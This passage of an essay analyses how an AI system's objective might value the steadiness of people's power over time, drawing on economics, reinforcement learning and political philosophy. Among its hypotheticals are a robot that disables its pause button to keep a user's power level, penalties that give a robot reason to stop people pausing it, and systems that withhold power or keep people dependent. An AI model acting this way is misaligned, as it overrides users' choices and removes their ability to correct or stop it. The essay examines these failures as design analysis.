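A penalty on squared changes between periods depends on the order of power levels and, unlike Gilboa's penalty, is smaller for a gradual climb than for a jump. From 2 to 8, the squared changes add up to 0.6 over sixty equal steps and 36 in a single step. But with a weight of 0.1 on squared changes, a one-period gain of more than 5 in the middle of a flat path lowers the score. Penalizing sudden changes more than gradual ones in this way therefore requires giving up monotonicity when temporary gains are large.

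The limit of ½ also becomes stricter as periods get shorter. Suppose somebody's power drops from 8 to 2 for a year and then returns to 8. With yearly periods, the plain sum falls by 6 and the heaviest monotonic penalty subtracts another 6. With daily periods, the sum falls by 6 × 365 = 2,190, but the penalty is still at most 6. If a daily objective never favors withholding a one-day gain, its penalty can therefore add less than 0.3 percent to the loss from that year.

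One possible fix is to score each path as if the person could leave some of their power unused. The path 4, 10 would then score at least as high as 4, 6, so extra power would never lower the score. The system would no longer have a reason to withhold the additional 4 units, but it would also have no reason to provide them.

### Penalizing only falls

Most people who object to fluctuating power are probably thinking of the drops. Suppose the objective subtracts $k$ for each unit of fall and nothing for a rise. Raising a middle period by $h$ adds $h$ to the sum and at most $h$ to the fall that follows, so the objective stays monotonic as long as $k \le 1$.

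The two penalties are closely related. Every path satisfies

$$\text{total change} = 2 \times \text{total falls} + (\text{last level} - \text{first level}),$$

so a charge of ½ on all changes equals a charge of 1 on falls, plus half the last level minus half the first. The table uses these two weights, the heaviest that keep each objective monotonic.

| Power path | Sum of logarithms | Sum of levels minus half of total change | Sum of levels minus total falls |
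|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 6.44 | 20 | 20 |
| 2, 2, 8, 8 | 5.55 | 17 | 20 |
| 8, 8, 2, 2 | 5.55 | 17 | 14 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 5.55 | 14 | 14 |
| 2, 8, 2, 8 | 5.55 | 11 | 14 |
| 8, 2, 8, 2 | 5.55 | 11 | 8 |

Only the penalty on falls ranks the rising path above the declining one. It also gives the rising path the same score as steady power, so it does not penalize starting with very little. A designer who cares about low starting levels would have to combine this penalty with a concave function.

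Shalev (1996), in *Loss Aversion in a Multi-Period Model*, generalizes this idea by giving gains and losses separate weights:

$$U = f(x_1) + \sum_{t=2}^{T}\Big[g_t\,(\text{rise into } t) - l_t\,(\text{fall into } t)\Big],$$

with rises and falls measured in $f$. Loss aversion means that $l_t$ is at least as large as $g_t$. The main axiom concerns mixing two paths, period by period, with a third. The mixing must not affect how the two paths rank, as long as the third path never rises between adjacent periods where either of them falls, or falls where either rises. Shalev notes that this kind of loss aversion is equivalent to Gilboa's aversion to variation when preferences are monotonic.

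A plain average over four periods fits the formula with weights of ¾, ½ and ¼ on changes into the second, third and fourth periods. The weights decline because earlier changes affect more of the path. According to Shalev, experiments by Tversky and Kahneman found that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as equal gains. If a designer applied this literally by doubling the weight on each fall, the path 4, 10, 4, 4 would score 4 + ¾ × 6 − 2 × ½ × 6 = 2.5, compared with 4 for steady power, so the system would refuse the person a temporary gain. With more periods left, the score for such a gain would fall further below 4, because the rise and the fall would both have weights near 1 before the fall's weight was doubled.

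Shalev leaves out monotonicity because people sometimes violate it. In experiments by Hsee and Abelson on salaries and class rankings, between 67 and 83 percent of participants expressed nonmonotonic preferences. Most preferred a rising sequence to one that stayed at the high final level throughout, and more chose a constant low level than chose a sequence that fell to that level. In another study, people who had held their hands in painfully cold water preferred a trial with extra, milder pain at the end to one without it.

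*Modeling nonmonotone preferences* (Wakai, 2011) likewise shows how a strong enough dislike of volatility can make preferences nonmonotonic. In its model of saving, consumption that only declines over time is never optimal for a person with these preferences.

These findings are a poor reason to let an AI system withhold power. Someone may reasonably decline to borrow a car because giving it back would be hard, but a system that never offers the car makes that choice for them.

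Habit formation can lead to the same problem without an explicit penalty on change. In a simple version, the value of each period is $f(x_t - a\,x_{t-1})$, where $a$ is the strength of the habit, so people judge their present level against what they had before. This assumes that the past matters only through habit. With the logarithm, $a = ½$ and a previous level of 4, the path 4, 4, 4 scores ln 2 + ln 2 + ln 2 = 2.08. The path 4, 7, 4 scores ln 2 + ln 5 + ln ½ = 1.61. Returning to 4 is so unpleasant after a period at 7 that the system would avoid offering the period at 7.

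### Do people want smooth paths or spread-out good periods?

In *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, Loewenstein and Prelec (1993) studied hypothetical choices about when to have good and bad experiences. They asked 95 Harvard undergraduates about dinner at a fancy French restaurant and dinner at a local Greek one. Of those who preferred the French dinner, 80 percent wanted it in one month rather than two. When asked to schedule both dinners, one each month, 57 percent put the French dinner second. People who seem impatient about a single event can still want a sequence that improves.

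The time between events also matters. Among 48 museum visitors in Chicago, 90 percent preferred seeing an unpleasant aunt this weekend and friends the next to the reverse. Only 52 percent chose that order when the second visit was 26 weeks away. An objective with a fixed reward for improvement would not reflect this difference.

The most relevant result for change penalties comes from 51 museum visitors who chose between plans for five Saturday nights. One question offered a French dinner on either the first or the third weekend, with all other meals at home, and 88 percent chose the third. When both plans also included a fancy lobster dinner on the fifth weekend, only 49 percent chose the third weekend for the French dinner.

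No objective that adds up separate values for levels and for changes between adjacent periods can explain the shift. The two plans have the same fourth and fifth weekends in each question, so adding the lobster dinner affects both plans equally. Loewenstein and Prelec conclude that people respond to how evenly a whole sequence spreads its good events. Their model compares what someone has received up to period $t$ with what they would have received under a perfectly even distribution:

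$$d_t = \frac{t}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i - \sum_{i=1}^{t} u_i, \qquad \text{Value} = \sum_t u_t + \beta\sum_t d_t + \sigma\sum_t |d_t|.$$

Here $u_i$ is the value of period $i$ and $n$ is the number of periods. A positive $\beta$ means the person likes improvement, and a negative $\sigma$ means they dislike value being spread unevenly across periods.

Applied to power, this model can reverse the ranking that a change penalty gives. The path 2, 8, 2, 8 deviates from an even distribution by a total of 6, while 2, 2, 8, 8 deviates by 12 because the person waits longer for their share. A person who only wanted their power spread evenly would therefore choose 2, 8, 2, 8, even though it has three times as much movement.

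People's preferences about dinners may be a poor guide to their preferences about power. A dinner is over when the evening ends, and a gap before the next one may even add to the pleasure. But someone who can drive only every other month has to arrange work and childcare around the months without a car, and spacing those months evenly would be little comfort. The survey shows that people care about more than adjacent changes, but a designer can't infer from it which kind of steadiness people want in their abilities.

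Copying the taste for improvement would be risky for another reason. If $\sigma = 0$, the formula gives extra value in the first period a weight of $1 - \beta(n-1)/2$. With 21 periods, this weight is negative for any $\beta$ above 0.1, so a system with this objective would reduce people's power early in life to make their later power count as a larger improvement.

People's answers also depend on the period they have in mind. Loewenstein and Prelec asked visitors when they would use two coupons for fancy dinners. The median delay before the second dinner was more than three times as long for people with a two-year deadline as for people with no deadline. Similarly, a survey about steady power over one year could produce different weights from a survey about ten years.

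### Comparing the present with the rest of the path

Wakai (2008), in *A Model of Utility Smoothing*, aims to capture the preference for spreading while keeping preferences consistent over time. In this model, a gain or loss is the difference between average future value and present value, and the person discounts gains more than losses. Mononen (2024), in *Dynamically Consistent Intertemporal Dual-Self Expected Utility*, generalizes the model and shows that it can be written as a choice between discount factors. For someone who wants smoothing, the formula is

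$$V_t = \min_{\delta \in [\delta_t^{\text{low}},\,\delta_t^{\text{high}}]} \big[(1-\delta)\,f(x_t) + \delta\,V_{t+1}\big].$$

The minimum always gives extra weight to the worse of the present and the future. It applies the low factor to the future when the future is better than the present, and the high factor when it is worse.

This formula can reproduce a reversal like the one in the dinner survey. Let a good period be worth 1 and a bad one 0, with factors of 0.6 and 0.8 in the first of three periods and 0.55 and 0.6 in the second. If the third period is bad, a sequence with one good period is worth 0.20 when that period comes first and 0.24 when it comes second. If the third period is also good, the sequence is worth 0.64 when the other good period comes first and 0.60 when it comes second.

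The objective is monotonic, because every level has a positive weight whichever factor applies. A designer can therefore make order matter without giving the system a reason to withhold power. But the effect of order can be small. If the factors are 0.1 above and below those that would weight four periods equally, and $f(x) = x$, then steady power of 5 is worth 5, the rising path 2, 2, 8, 8 is worth 4.21, and the alternating path 2, 8, 2, 8 is worth 4.11. Nearly all of the alternating path's penalty is therefore for unevenness rather than order.

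The key axiom for consistency is history independence. If two paths start with the same levels, their ranking can't depend on what those levels were. Gilboa's objective violates this. With a penalty of ½ per unit of change, it ranks 2 then 8 above 8 then 2 for someone whose last level was 2, but reverses the ranking if their last level was 8. Mononen proves that, under history independence, the broader class of preferences on which Gilboa builds reduces to ordinary discounted utility, which has no change penalty.

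A penalty on change can reasonably depend on history, just as the cost of moving house depends on where someone lives now. This dependence need not make the system abandon its plans, as long as it stores each person's most recent level of power and includes the next change from that level in its calculation. If it discarded that level at each step, it would not penalize the first change of every new plan.

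### Training a system to limit variance

Researchers in reinforcement learning have mostly penalized variance, either in the return (the total discounted reward from a run) or in the rewards at single steps. The older approach penalizes differences in the return from one run to another. The other penalizes differences between single-step rewards and their overall average, whether within a run or between runs.

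Only the per-step variance detects foreseeable fluctuation. If the reward is a person's power and the path is certain to be 2, 8, 2, 8, the total is always 20 and its variance is zero. The per-step variance, with equal weights, is 9. Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, give the example of a stock that ends the day at its opening price after large movements in between. They define the per-step quantity, which they call reward volatility, as

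$$\nu^2 = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,(R_t - J)^2,$$

where $R_t$ is the reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $J$ is the discounted average reward. They prove that it limits the variance of the return, $\sigma^2$:

$$\sigma^2 \le \frac{\nu^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The inequality holds because the return, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, is a weighted average of the rewards, and the squared deviation of an average can't exceed the average of the squared deviations. The two sides are equal when chance sets one constant reward for the whole run, as when a single coin toss decides between power 2 forever and power 8 forever.

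That toss also has a per-step variance of 9, the same as the foreseeable alternation between 2 and 8. So per-step variance mixes risk with unevenness, as discounted expected utility does. Without discounting, it also doesn't depend on the order of the rewards. Bisi and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't capture correlations between rewards at different times. Penalizing it may often produce smoother behavior, but it doesn't measure how much rewards change from one step to the next.

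Sobel derived formulas for the variance of the discounted return in 1982, but *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2017) notes that his study gave no algorithm for optimizing that variance. Filar, Kallenberg and Lee studied a long-run version of per-step variance in 1989, using the share of time the system spends in each situation.

In *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) explain why the variance of the total is hard to control. Their proof takes the puzzle of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums and turns it into a decision problem. A coin flip either ends the process with a total of zero or sends the agent through the list, where it chooses whether to add or subtract each number. The total has zero variance only if the additions and subtractions cancel, so finding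 a zero-variance policy means solving the puzzle. The puzzle is NP-hard, so a method that solved every case efficiently would also give efficient solutions to a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

The result is less discouraging when the numbers are small, because Mannor and Tsitsiklis give algorithms whose running time grows with the size of the numbers. A designer could round power levels to keep the numbers small. For problems with a fixed number of steps, *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still described the field as lacking an efficient approach and set out to provide one.

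The effects of these policies on people are more worrying than the computing time. Suppose a coin flip gives someone power 0 or 1 this year, and a robot can choose either level for next year. Mannor and Tsitsiklis use the same numbers as rewards to show that a policy can benefit from remembering past rewards. If the robot must keep the variance of each person's two-year total at zero, it gives 1 to an unlucky person and 0 to a lucky one. Everyone then has a total of exactly 1, but only because the robot denies lucky people a good second year.

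An agent penalized for variance in its total reward may seek losses later if its early rewards are unexpectedly large. This violates the usual planning principle that the rest of an optimal plan is also optimal from where it begins. The best policy can even be random, so a robot might decide at random whether to help.

Memory can also make a system keep withholding power. Suppose a system maximizes the average minus half the variance, and could give someone 4 units of power in the first period and 10 in the second. It would plan to give 4 and then 6. If it looked only at the future when the second period arrived, it would give the full 10, because a single period has no variance. If it remembered the 4, it would still give only 6.

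Per-step variance has its own difficulty, because the average $J$ depends on the policy. The penalty for a given level of power therefore changes as the system learns. Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2020), in *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by holding the average fixed at a number $y$ while they improve the policy, then updating $y$ and repeating. During each round, any ordinary learning method can maximize the reward

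$$\hat r = r - \lambda r^2 + 2\lambda r y,$$

where $r$ is the original reward and $\lambda$ is the weight on variance. Their version performed better than earlier variance-averse methods in simulated robot tasks.

The transformed reward $\hat r$ rises with power only up to a ceiling of $y + 1/(2\lambda)$, then falls. With $\lambda = ½$, the ceiling is one unit above the person's current average.

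The method can therefore trap someone at a low level of power. Suppose the robot can keep a person's power steady at either 4 or 10, and currently keeps it at 4. Then $y = 4$, and the transformed reward is 12 for staying at 4 and 4·10 + 10 − 50 = 0 for moving to 10. The robot leaves the person at 4, although the full objective is 10 for a steady power of 10 and 4 for a steady power of 4. Zhang and colleagues prove that no round makes the objective worse, but that doesn't guarantee that the method finds the best policy.

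A penalty on absolute changes is much simpler to implement. The designer adds each person's previous level of power to the state description and subtracts $c\,|x_t - x_{t-1}|$ from the reward. Standard planning then works as long as measured power depends only on the state. In Heitzig and Potham's approach, power also depends on the robot's policy, so the robot would have to keep updating its estimates of power as its policy improved.

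### Comparing with what would have happened anyway

AI safety researchers have used related penalties to limit the side effects of an AI system's actions. Attainable utility preservation penalizes an agent for any change, up or down, in how well it could pursue a set of other goals. Relative reachability penalizes the agent only for making situations harder to reach. In their usual forms, both methods compare the result of an action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, rather than with the previous period. Both also measure what the agent could achieve, so using them here would require measuring a person's power instead.

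The table shows how such penalties would differ from penalties on change over time. Each entry is the number of units of power that would be penalized.

| Event | Person's power before and after | Power if the robot does nothing | All changes over time | Falls over time | Any difference from doing nothing | Losses compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot unlocks a door | 2, then 8 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
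| Robot prevents an eviction | 5, then 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Illness strikes and the robot can't help | 8, then 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot locks a door | 8, then 2 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Penalizing gains makes sense when the penalty concerns the agent's own abilities, because an agent that becomes much more capable of pursuing unrelated goals may be acquiring power its designers don't want it to have. When the penalty concerns people's power, the same rule penalizes the robot for unlocking the door and for preventing the eviction, while a rule that penalizes only losses does neither.

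Comparing with inaction also separates harm the robot causes from bad luck. A penalty on falls in power over time gives the robot a reason to prevent an illness, while a penalty on losses relative to inaction does not. But a penalty on falls also gives the robot a reason to stop people from choosing a temporary drop in power, such as pausing the robot. A system that held everyone's position fixed could also do other harm.

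The comparison with inaction works worst when people depend on the robot. Suppose a robot's daily help keeps someone's power at 8 instead of 2, and one day the robot stops helping. Stopping is the same as doing nothing, so neither of the penalties based on inaction penalizes it. A penalty on falls over time penalizes the full 6-unit drop. To cover this case with a comparison to inaction, the designer would have to define "doing nothing" as continuing the help people rely on.

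## Is stable power valuable in itself, or only for what it lets people do?

The penalties described so far lower the value assigned to uneven or changing power, but they don't establish why steadiness is worth having. One possible reason is that people can do more with power they can count on. If so, unsteady power should already score lower on a good enough measure of what people can do, and a separate penalty might count the same loss twice. If steadiness is good in itself, the penalty belongs in the objective no matter how good the measure is.

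### Plans depend on reliable control

Jeremy Bentham, in *Principles of the Civil Code*, argued that the main task of law is to provide security, so that people can expect to keep what they have. People feel pleasure and pain about the future as well as the present, so they need protection from future losses as well as present ones. Expectation lets them form a "general plan of conduct" and joins the separate moments of a life into a whole. When events defeat an expectation that the law created, the person suffers disappointment as well as the loss.

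Bentham wanted events to match people's expectations, which is different from wanting events to stay constant. A shepherd who loses the use of a mountain pasture every winter, as everyone expects, isn't disappointed, but would be if an official changed the rules and took it away one July, even if the pasture was available for the same number of days that year.

*The Contribution of Security to Well-Being* (Herington 2019) describes the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how plans rely on the future. On this account, a plan commits a person to an end without settling every step. A teacher can plan to grade exams this afternoon without working out the details. But if the teacher believes that grading requires fetching the papers from the office, the plan is rational only if the teacher also intends to fetch them and believes this will be possible.

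Long projects have more steps that require control, so unreliable control affects them most. Suppose a laboratory has a 90 percent chance of being open in any given month, independently of other months. A project that needs the laboratory for one month has a 90 percent chance of success, but one that needs it for ten consecutive months has only about a 35 percent chance.

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), connected long projects with autonomy. He described autonomous people as part authors of their own lives, who need options with lasting consequences as well as trivial ones. In one of his examples, a woman shares an island with a predator and spends all her effort on escaping it, so she never decides anything else. In another, a man at the bottom of a pit has enough food but can choose only things like when to eat or sleep. The man's power is steady, but he has no options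 with lasting consequences, so Raz's argument supports giving people such options rather than steadiness as such.

Stephen John, whose argument Herington examines, draws a stronger conclusion from Bratman's theory. John holds that being able to make reasonable plans is part of well-being, and that a reasonable plan must rest on assumptions that are likely to be true. Anyone who makes a plan assumes they will survive and stay healthy enough to carry it out. John concludes that someone who faces a grave risk to their health can't plan reasonably and is worse off, even if the harm never happens and they never learn of the risk.

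Herington replies that people base their plans on what they believe. In one of his examples, Dina wrongly believes she has a heart defect with a 30 percent chance of killing her each year. She is safe, but she makes only short plans and achieves little. In another, Bao really has the defect, but a laboratory mix-up leads everyone to think she is healthy, and she plans as freely as anybody else. So planning requires people to believe they are secure, while the actual risk affects how likely their plans are to succeed.

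An AI system could hold someone's power at 5 for years, but the person wouldn't get the benefits of planning if they expected that power to collapse at any moment. The system could also falsely reassure people that their power would last, and some of their plans would then fail.

### Security and other people's goodwill

Jonathan Wolff argues that a good society offers its citizens "genuine opportunities for secure functionings," where functionings are the things people manage to do or be, such as staying healthy or taking part in community life. In *Disadvantage* (2007), he and Avner de-Shalit count people as disadvantaged if, unlike others, they have to risk one functioning to protect another, for example by taking a dangerous job to pay the rent.

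*Interview with Jonathan Wolff* (Berges, 2006) points out that the book also treats disadvantage as plural. If disadvantage is plural, a single total for power can hide insecurity. Someone who has reliable health care but no stable housing one year, and stable housing but no reliable health care the next, may have the same total in both years.

Herington defines security as the probability of having at least a certain amount of some good, either at one moment or continuously. Suppose the good is power and the minimum is 4 in each of two periods. A person whose power follows the path 5, 5 is certain to stay at or above the minimum, while a person on the path 2, 8 has no chance of doing so, even if they know both levels in advance. But a person on the path 4, 8 is as secure as one on the path 6, 6. An objective based on security would therefore protect a minimum level of power and ignore variation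 above it.

Philip Pettit belongs to the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that people are unfree whenever they live at someone else's mercy. His argument doesn't depend on how much a person can do or how likely they are to lose that ability. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes a definition of his, under which one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere, "with impunity and at will," in certain choices the other could make. The standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave may be able to do a great deal every day for life, but only because the master allows it.

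Interference that a person controls can reduce their options without dominating them. *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality* (Moen, 2023) recounts Pettit's example of someone who gives a friend the key to their alcohol cupboard and tells the friend to return it only on 24 hours' notice. When the friend refuses an immediate request, the owner has fewer options that evening. But the friend doesn't dominate the owner, because the friend is following the owner's instructions.

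### Does probability already account for insecurity?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend a liberal view of freedom as the absence of interference, reply that a good measure of freedom already accounts for insecurity. In *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, Carter (2013) measures overall freedom by the combinations of actions open to a person, weighted by how likely other people are to prevent each combination. He writes that he is probably free to shoot a policeman on Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, but not on all three days, because the police would lock him up after the first shooting. Someone who can do any one of three actions, but no more than one, has three possible sets of actions, while someone who can do any combination of them has seven.

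On this view, a threat reduces freedom even when it doesn't remove any single option. When a robber demands "your money or your life," the victim can still keep the money or stay alive, but can't do both.

Pettit objects that, on the liberal view, people can free themselves by groveling, since flattering a powerful person makes interference less likely. Moen explains Kramer's answer with the case of Ernest, who can eat an apple only after ingratiating himself with a bully named Barry. Ernest was already free to grovel and then eat the apple, so groveling gives him no new freedom. Barry has also made it impossible for Ernest to both eat the apple and keep his dignity.

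The liberal view also explains why the slave of a kind master is less free than other people. *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"* (Carter and Shnayderman, 2018) points out that the master may change his mind, sell the slave or die. The slave could be virtually as free as anyone else only if all of these were extremely unlikely, which Carter and Shnayderman consider wildly unrealistic.

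Republicans answer that even then the slave would be unfree. Pettit holds that a person is free only if others are unable to interfere, however unlikely they are to do so. Carter and Shnayderman object that by this standard nobody is ever free to do anything, since almost anyone could stab a family member with a kitchen knife. Pettit can reply that the attacker would face punishment and so couldn't act with impunity. But legal protection depends on officials choosing to enforce the law, and people could always seize control of the state.

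Republicans have two ways to resist this conclusion. First, Pettit's later work uses criteria such as the "eyeball test," which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. The test doesn't require interference to be impossible. Second, *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit 2019) defends the view against a version of the impossibility charge by arguing, as Moen reports it, that no group could coordinate to take over the legal system as long as citizens stay vigilant. Moen answers that the norms behind this vigilance can change, so people still depend on one another's wills.

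In practice, the two sides often agree about who is freer than whom, a claim Carter called the "equivalent-judgements thesis" in 2008. *Non-domination and pure negative liberty* argues that neither side explains the liberty people lose under domination.

The table separates the concerns behind these arguments with three cases: foreseeable unevenness, risk, and dependence on someone's will.

| Case | Can the person plan? | Is a minimum power of 4 secure? | Is the person at someone's mercy? |
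|---|---|---|---|
| Power falls from 8 to 2 every winter, as expected | Yes, except for projects that need the winter | No | No |
| Power stays at 5, but illness could end it at any time | Not far ahead, if they know the risk | No | No |
| Power stays at 5 because a reliable landlord chooses not to interfere | Yes, if they trust the landlord | Yes | Yes |

The planning arguments are mainly about risk, because people can plan around most dips in power that they foresee. The idea of secure functionings also gives a reason to prevent foreseeable dips, but only those that take someone below the minimum. Pettit's argument is about dependence, which may not show up in the path of a person's power over time.

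### When an AI system could take the power away

The dispute between liberals and republicans matters most when whoever is in control is very powerful and very reliable, as many designers hope helpful AI systems will be. Suppose a robot can give Ana a power of 8 by helping her every day, but her power would fall to 2 if the help ended. The robot could instead teach her enough to have a power of 5 without help.

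If the objective is her expected power in a later period, it favors keeping her dependent on the robot as long as the chance of the help ending is below one half. If the objective is instead the expected value of minus the reciprocal of her power, which is more averse to low levels, that chance must be below one in five. Both objectives therefore favor dependence when the help is almost certain to continue. A penalty on fluctuation doesn't change this, because power that stays at 8 is as steady as power that stays at 5.

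Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's argument to a friendly superintelligent AI. If such an AI could override people's choices at will, they would be no freer than the pets of a kind owner. It wouldn't be enough for the AI to ask people what they want. Sparrow argues that citizens are free under a government only if they can check it when it fails to convince them, and ultimately overthrow it.

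Sparrow thinks the AI must be unable to harm people, so even a guarantee that it will never want to would not satisfy him. He doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence, and sees a strong reason to stop research that might lead to superintelligence. He also argues that people find it harder to plan while worrying about how a superior will respond.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's reasoning would also give people a reason to hope that God doesn't exist, since God could interfere at will and nobody could remove God from power. Anyone who would welcome a perfectly good God must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck suggests that domination by a friendly AI might not be so bad.

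The comparison is less reassuring for AI systems companies actually build. On the definition Luck uses, God's goodness follows from knowing everything and being perfectly free, so it can't fail. People have to estimate how reliable an AI system is, and its owner could retrain it, raise its price or shut it down.

The robot's calculation may leave this danger out. Heitzig and Potham's measure uses the robot's actual policy, so if that policy is to keep helping Ana, the robot counts her power as 8, even though it could stop helping her at any moment. They suggest that the robot plan as though it might stop working, which accounts for breakdowns but not for its ability to act differently while it still works.

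Oberman's measure, which counts what a person can guarantee no matter what an assistant says, is closer to Pettit's view. A designer could extend it from advice to actions by counting only what Ana could still do no matter what the robot did. But if the robot is strong enough to lock her in, her score is zero whether it teaches her or keeps her dependent. Carter and Shnayderman's knife example shows that the same problem arises between people.

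The extended measure becomes useful if the robot can give up some of its abilities, for instance by handing Ana the only key to her house or a switch that it can't disable. Each ability it gives up can raise the power she is guaranteed to have. Kramer's liberal view supports a similar approach. In a passage that Carter and Shnayderman quote, he says the best way to make oppression unlikely is usually to minimize the accumulation of oppressive powers.

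A robot can also dominate people by keeping their power steady. A friend who refuses to unlock someone's drinks cupboard because the owner asked for this in advance is following the owner's wishes. But a robot that disables its pause button to prevent a drop in its user's power overrides what the user wants, and the user no longer decides whether their power stays level.

*Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) describes a less visible kind of domination, in which one party controls another person's information or circumstances well enough to determine what they choose, whatever that person's values. It warns that growing dependence on AI systems exposes people to this. The problem is whether the influence was legitimate, even if the dominated person gains from the choice.

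### Does a separate penalty count the same loss twice?

Suppose a community workshop has four machines. Under one arrangement, the same two machines are open every day. Under the other, all four are open every other day and none are open the rest of the time. Both arrangements average two open machines per day.

| What the measure counts | Two machines open every day | Four machines open on alternate days |
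|---|---|---|
| Machines open per day, on average | 2 | 2 |
| Projects that need one machine on two consecutive days | 2 | 0 |
| One-day errands that can wait for an open day | 2 | 4 |

The table assumes one possible project and one possible errand for each machine. A measure that looks only at the current day can't tell the arrangements apart on average. A measure that looks at least two days ahead can, and its ranking depends on which tasks it counts. If it gives two-day projects a weight of $w$ and errands a weight of $1-w$, the steady arrangement scores

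$$2w + 2(1-w) = 2,$$

and the alternating one scores $4(1-w)$. The steady arrangement ranks higher only if $w$ is greater than ½.

Looking ahead also evens out measured power over time. On a closed day, the person can still plan an errand for tomorrow, so a measure that looks two days ahead without discounting stays constant from day to day under each arrangement. A penalty on fluctuation in these readings would therefore be zero. The measure already accounts for the instability by lowering or raising the level of power.

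With discounting, some fluctuation remains. If an errand tomorrow counts for 0.9 of an errand today and the measure counts only errands, the alternating arrangement gives readings of 4 and 3.6. The logarithm's penalty for this fluctuation is equivalent to lowering the average reading by only about 0.14 percent.

Double counting becomes serious when the designer combines a forward-looking measure with a penalty on daily access. With $w = ¾$, the forward-looking measure values the alternating arrangement at 1 and the steady one at 2. Taking the square root of the number of open machines each day gives equivalent steady levels of 1 and 2 as well. Either method alone makes the alternating arrangement half as valuable as the steady one. Applying both would make it a quarter as valuable, although the person lost the two-day projects only once.

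For someone who only has errands to do, the penalty would be a mistake even by itself. The alternating arrangement lets them do twice as much, but the square root of daily access gives it half the score. A similar problem arises for projects that need a short peak of power.

Counting combinations of actions, as Carter does, can also favor steady power without a penalty on fluctuation. Suppose a person can use at most one machine a day. If two machines are open on each of two days, the person has three options each day, counting doing nothing, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 possible histories. If four machines are open on one day and none on the other, there are 5 × 1 = 5. But if the person can use every open machine on the same day, both arrangements give 16 histories. Steadiness helps under the one-machine limit because the person doesn't have time to use all four machines on the day they are open.

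A designer still has to decide how far ahead the measure extends and how many long projects it includes. The measure would undervalue reliable control if it covered mostly short tasks or extended only one day ahead. If extending it further takes too much computation, a penalty on fluctuation could serve as a rough substitute. The designer should then reduce the penalty as the measure improves, because the measure will already include more of what the penalty stands in for.

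### What could a further penalty represent?

Bentham divides the harm of an attack on someone's property into four parts, which help show what a measure of power leaves out. Non-possession is not having the thing, and it counts as a loss even if the owner never finds out. The pain of loss comes from having built a life around the thing. The fear of loss spoils people's enjoyment of what they still have and drives them into tiring precautions. The destruction of industry happens when people stop working because they expect to lose the results.

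A good measure of power already counts being without something, including the loss of tools that a person needs for later projects. It doesn't count pain or fear, since people can feel both without losing any ability. Someone who saves money as a precaution or stays home to guard their property may have fewer options, but the measure can count the lost options separately from the fear.

Discouragement is harder to classify. Heitzig and Potham's measure of power depends on what a person could achieve by trying, so someone who has stopped trying keeps the same power. But their 2025 model assumes that people are pessimistic about the robot. If that pessimism leads people to choose less effective actions, their measured power falls, and a penalty for lack of trust in the robot would partly count the same loss twice.

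These harms require different terms in the objective. The pain of loss depends on power falling below what the person expected. Fear depends on how likely they think a loss is, even if none occurs. The effort of finding new carers or making new plans depends on actual changes. A penalty on unevenness is a poor substitute for any of these terms because it ignores expectations and the order of events.

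A penalty based on one person's power over time cannot account for all the harms Bentham describes. He observes that fear and discouragement spread from the victim of an attack to other property owners. If an AI system cut off one tenant without warning, the neighbors might abandon their own plans even though their power had not changed. The size of such effects is an empirical question.

### Two lives with the same achievements

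Something has final value if it is worth having for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is worth having for what it leads to. Carter points out that freedom can be valuable as such, apart from the value of any particular option, and still be only a means. For example, someone who can't predict their own future desires has a reason to keep many options open. An AI system that doesn't know people's goals has a similar reason to protect their reliable control in general, whether or not that control has final value.

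Herington tests whether security is valuable for its own sake by comparing Bao, who has the hidden heart defect, with Carol, who is healthy. They live outwardly identical lives from thirty to forty and then die in a car accident. Many people would rather have Carol's life, but Herington argues that Bao's turned out no worse. Carol's life was the better prospect beforehand because Bao was likely to die early, but the test is whether Bao's life was worse given that the defect never harmed her.

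Herington reaches this answer on several theories of well-being. If well-being is pleasure, the defect made no difference, because Bao never felt afraid. If it is getting what one wants, Bao may have wanted to be free of such risks. But Herington doubts that satisfying a desire benefits someone who never learns whether it was satisfied, and compares Bao's desire to wanting a stranger on the subway to find you attractive. If only fully informed desires count, an informed Bao would know that the defect was never going to harm her, so she would have little reason to mind it.

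Herington gives a higher status to belief in one's own security, which he calls "basically good," his term for parts of well-being and whatever those parts require. The belief is more than a means to happiness because people need it to make plans, and achievement requires planning. For example, planning and building a business worth a million dollars is an achievement, while inheriting the same amount is not.

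Bao's case concerns risk, so we need another pair of lives to test steadiness. Suppose Nadia and Ruth are potters who make the same pots, keep the same friends, and work and rest on the same days for thirty years. Nadia can reach her studio at any time. Ruth's studio is on an island, and the tide covers the path at times she knows in advance. At low tide she can also use her neighbors' kilns, so her average power is the same as Nadia's. She happens never to want to cross at high tide.

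One argument that Nadia's life was better starts from the idea that people should be in charge of their own lives. Nadia could have worked whenever she chose, while Ruth could work when she wanted only because her wishes happened to fit the tides. Some goods depend on what would happen in other circumstances. In Pettit's example, someone is your friend only if they would still care about you if, say, you were poor. Similarly, perhaps people control their work only if they could also have done it on the days when they didn't want to.

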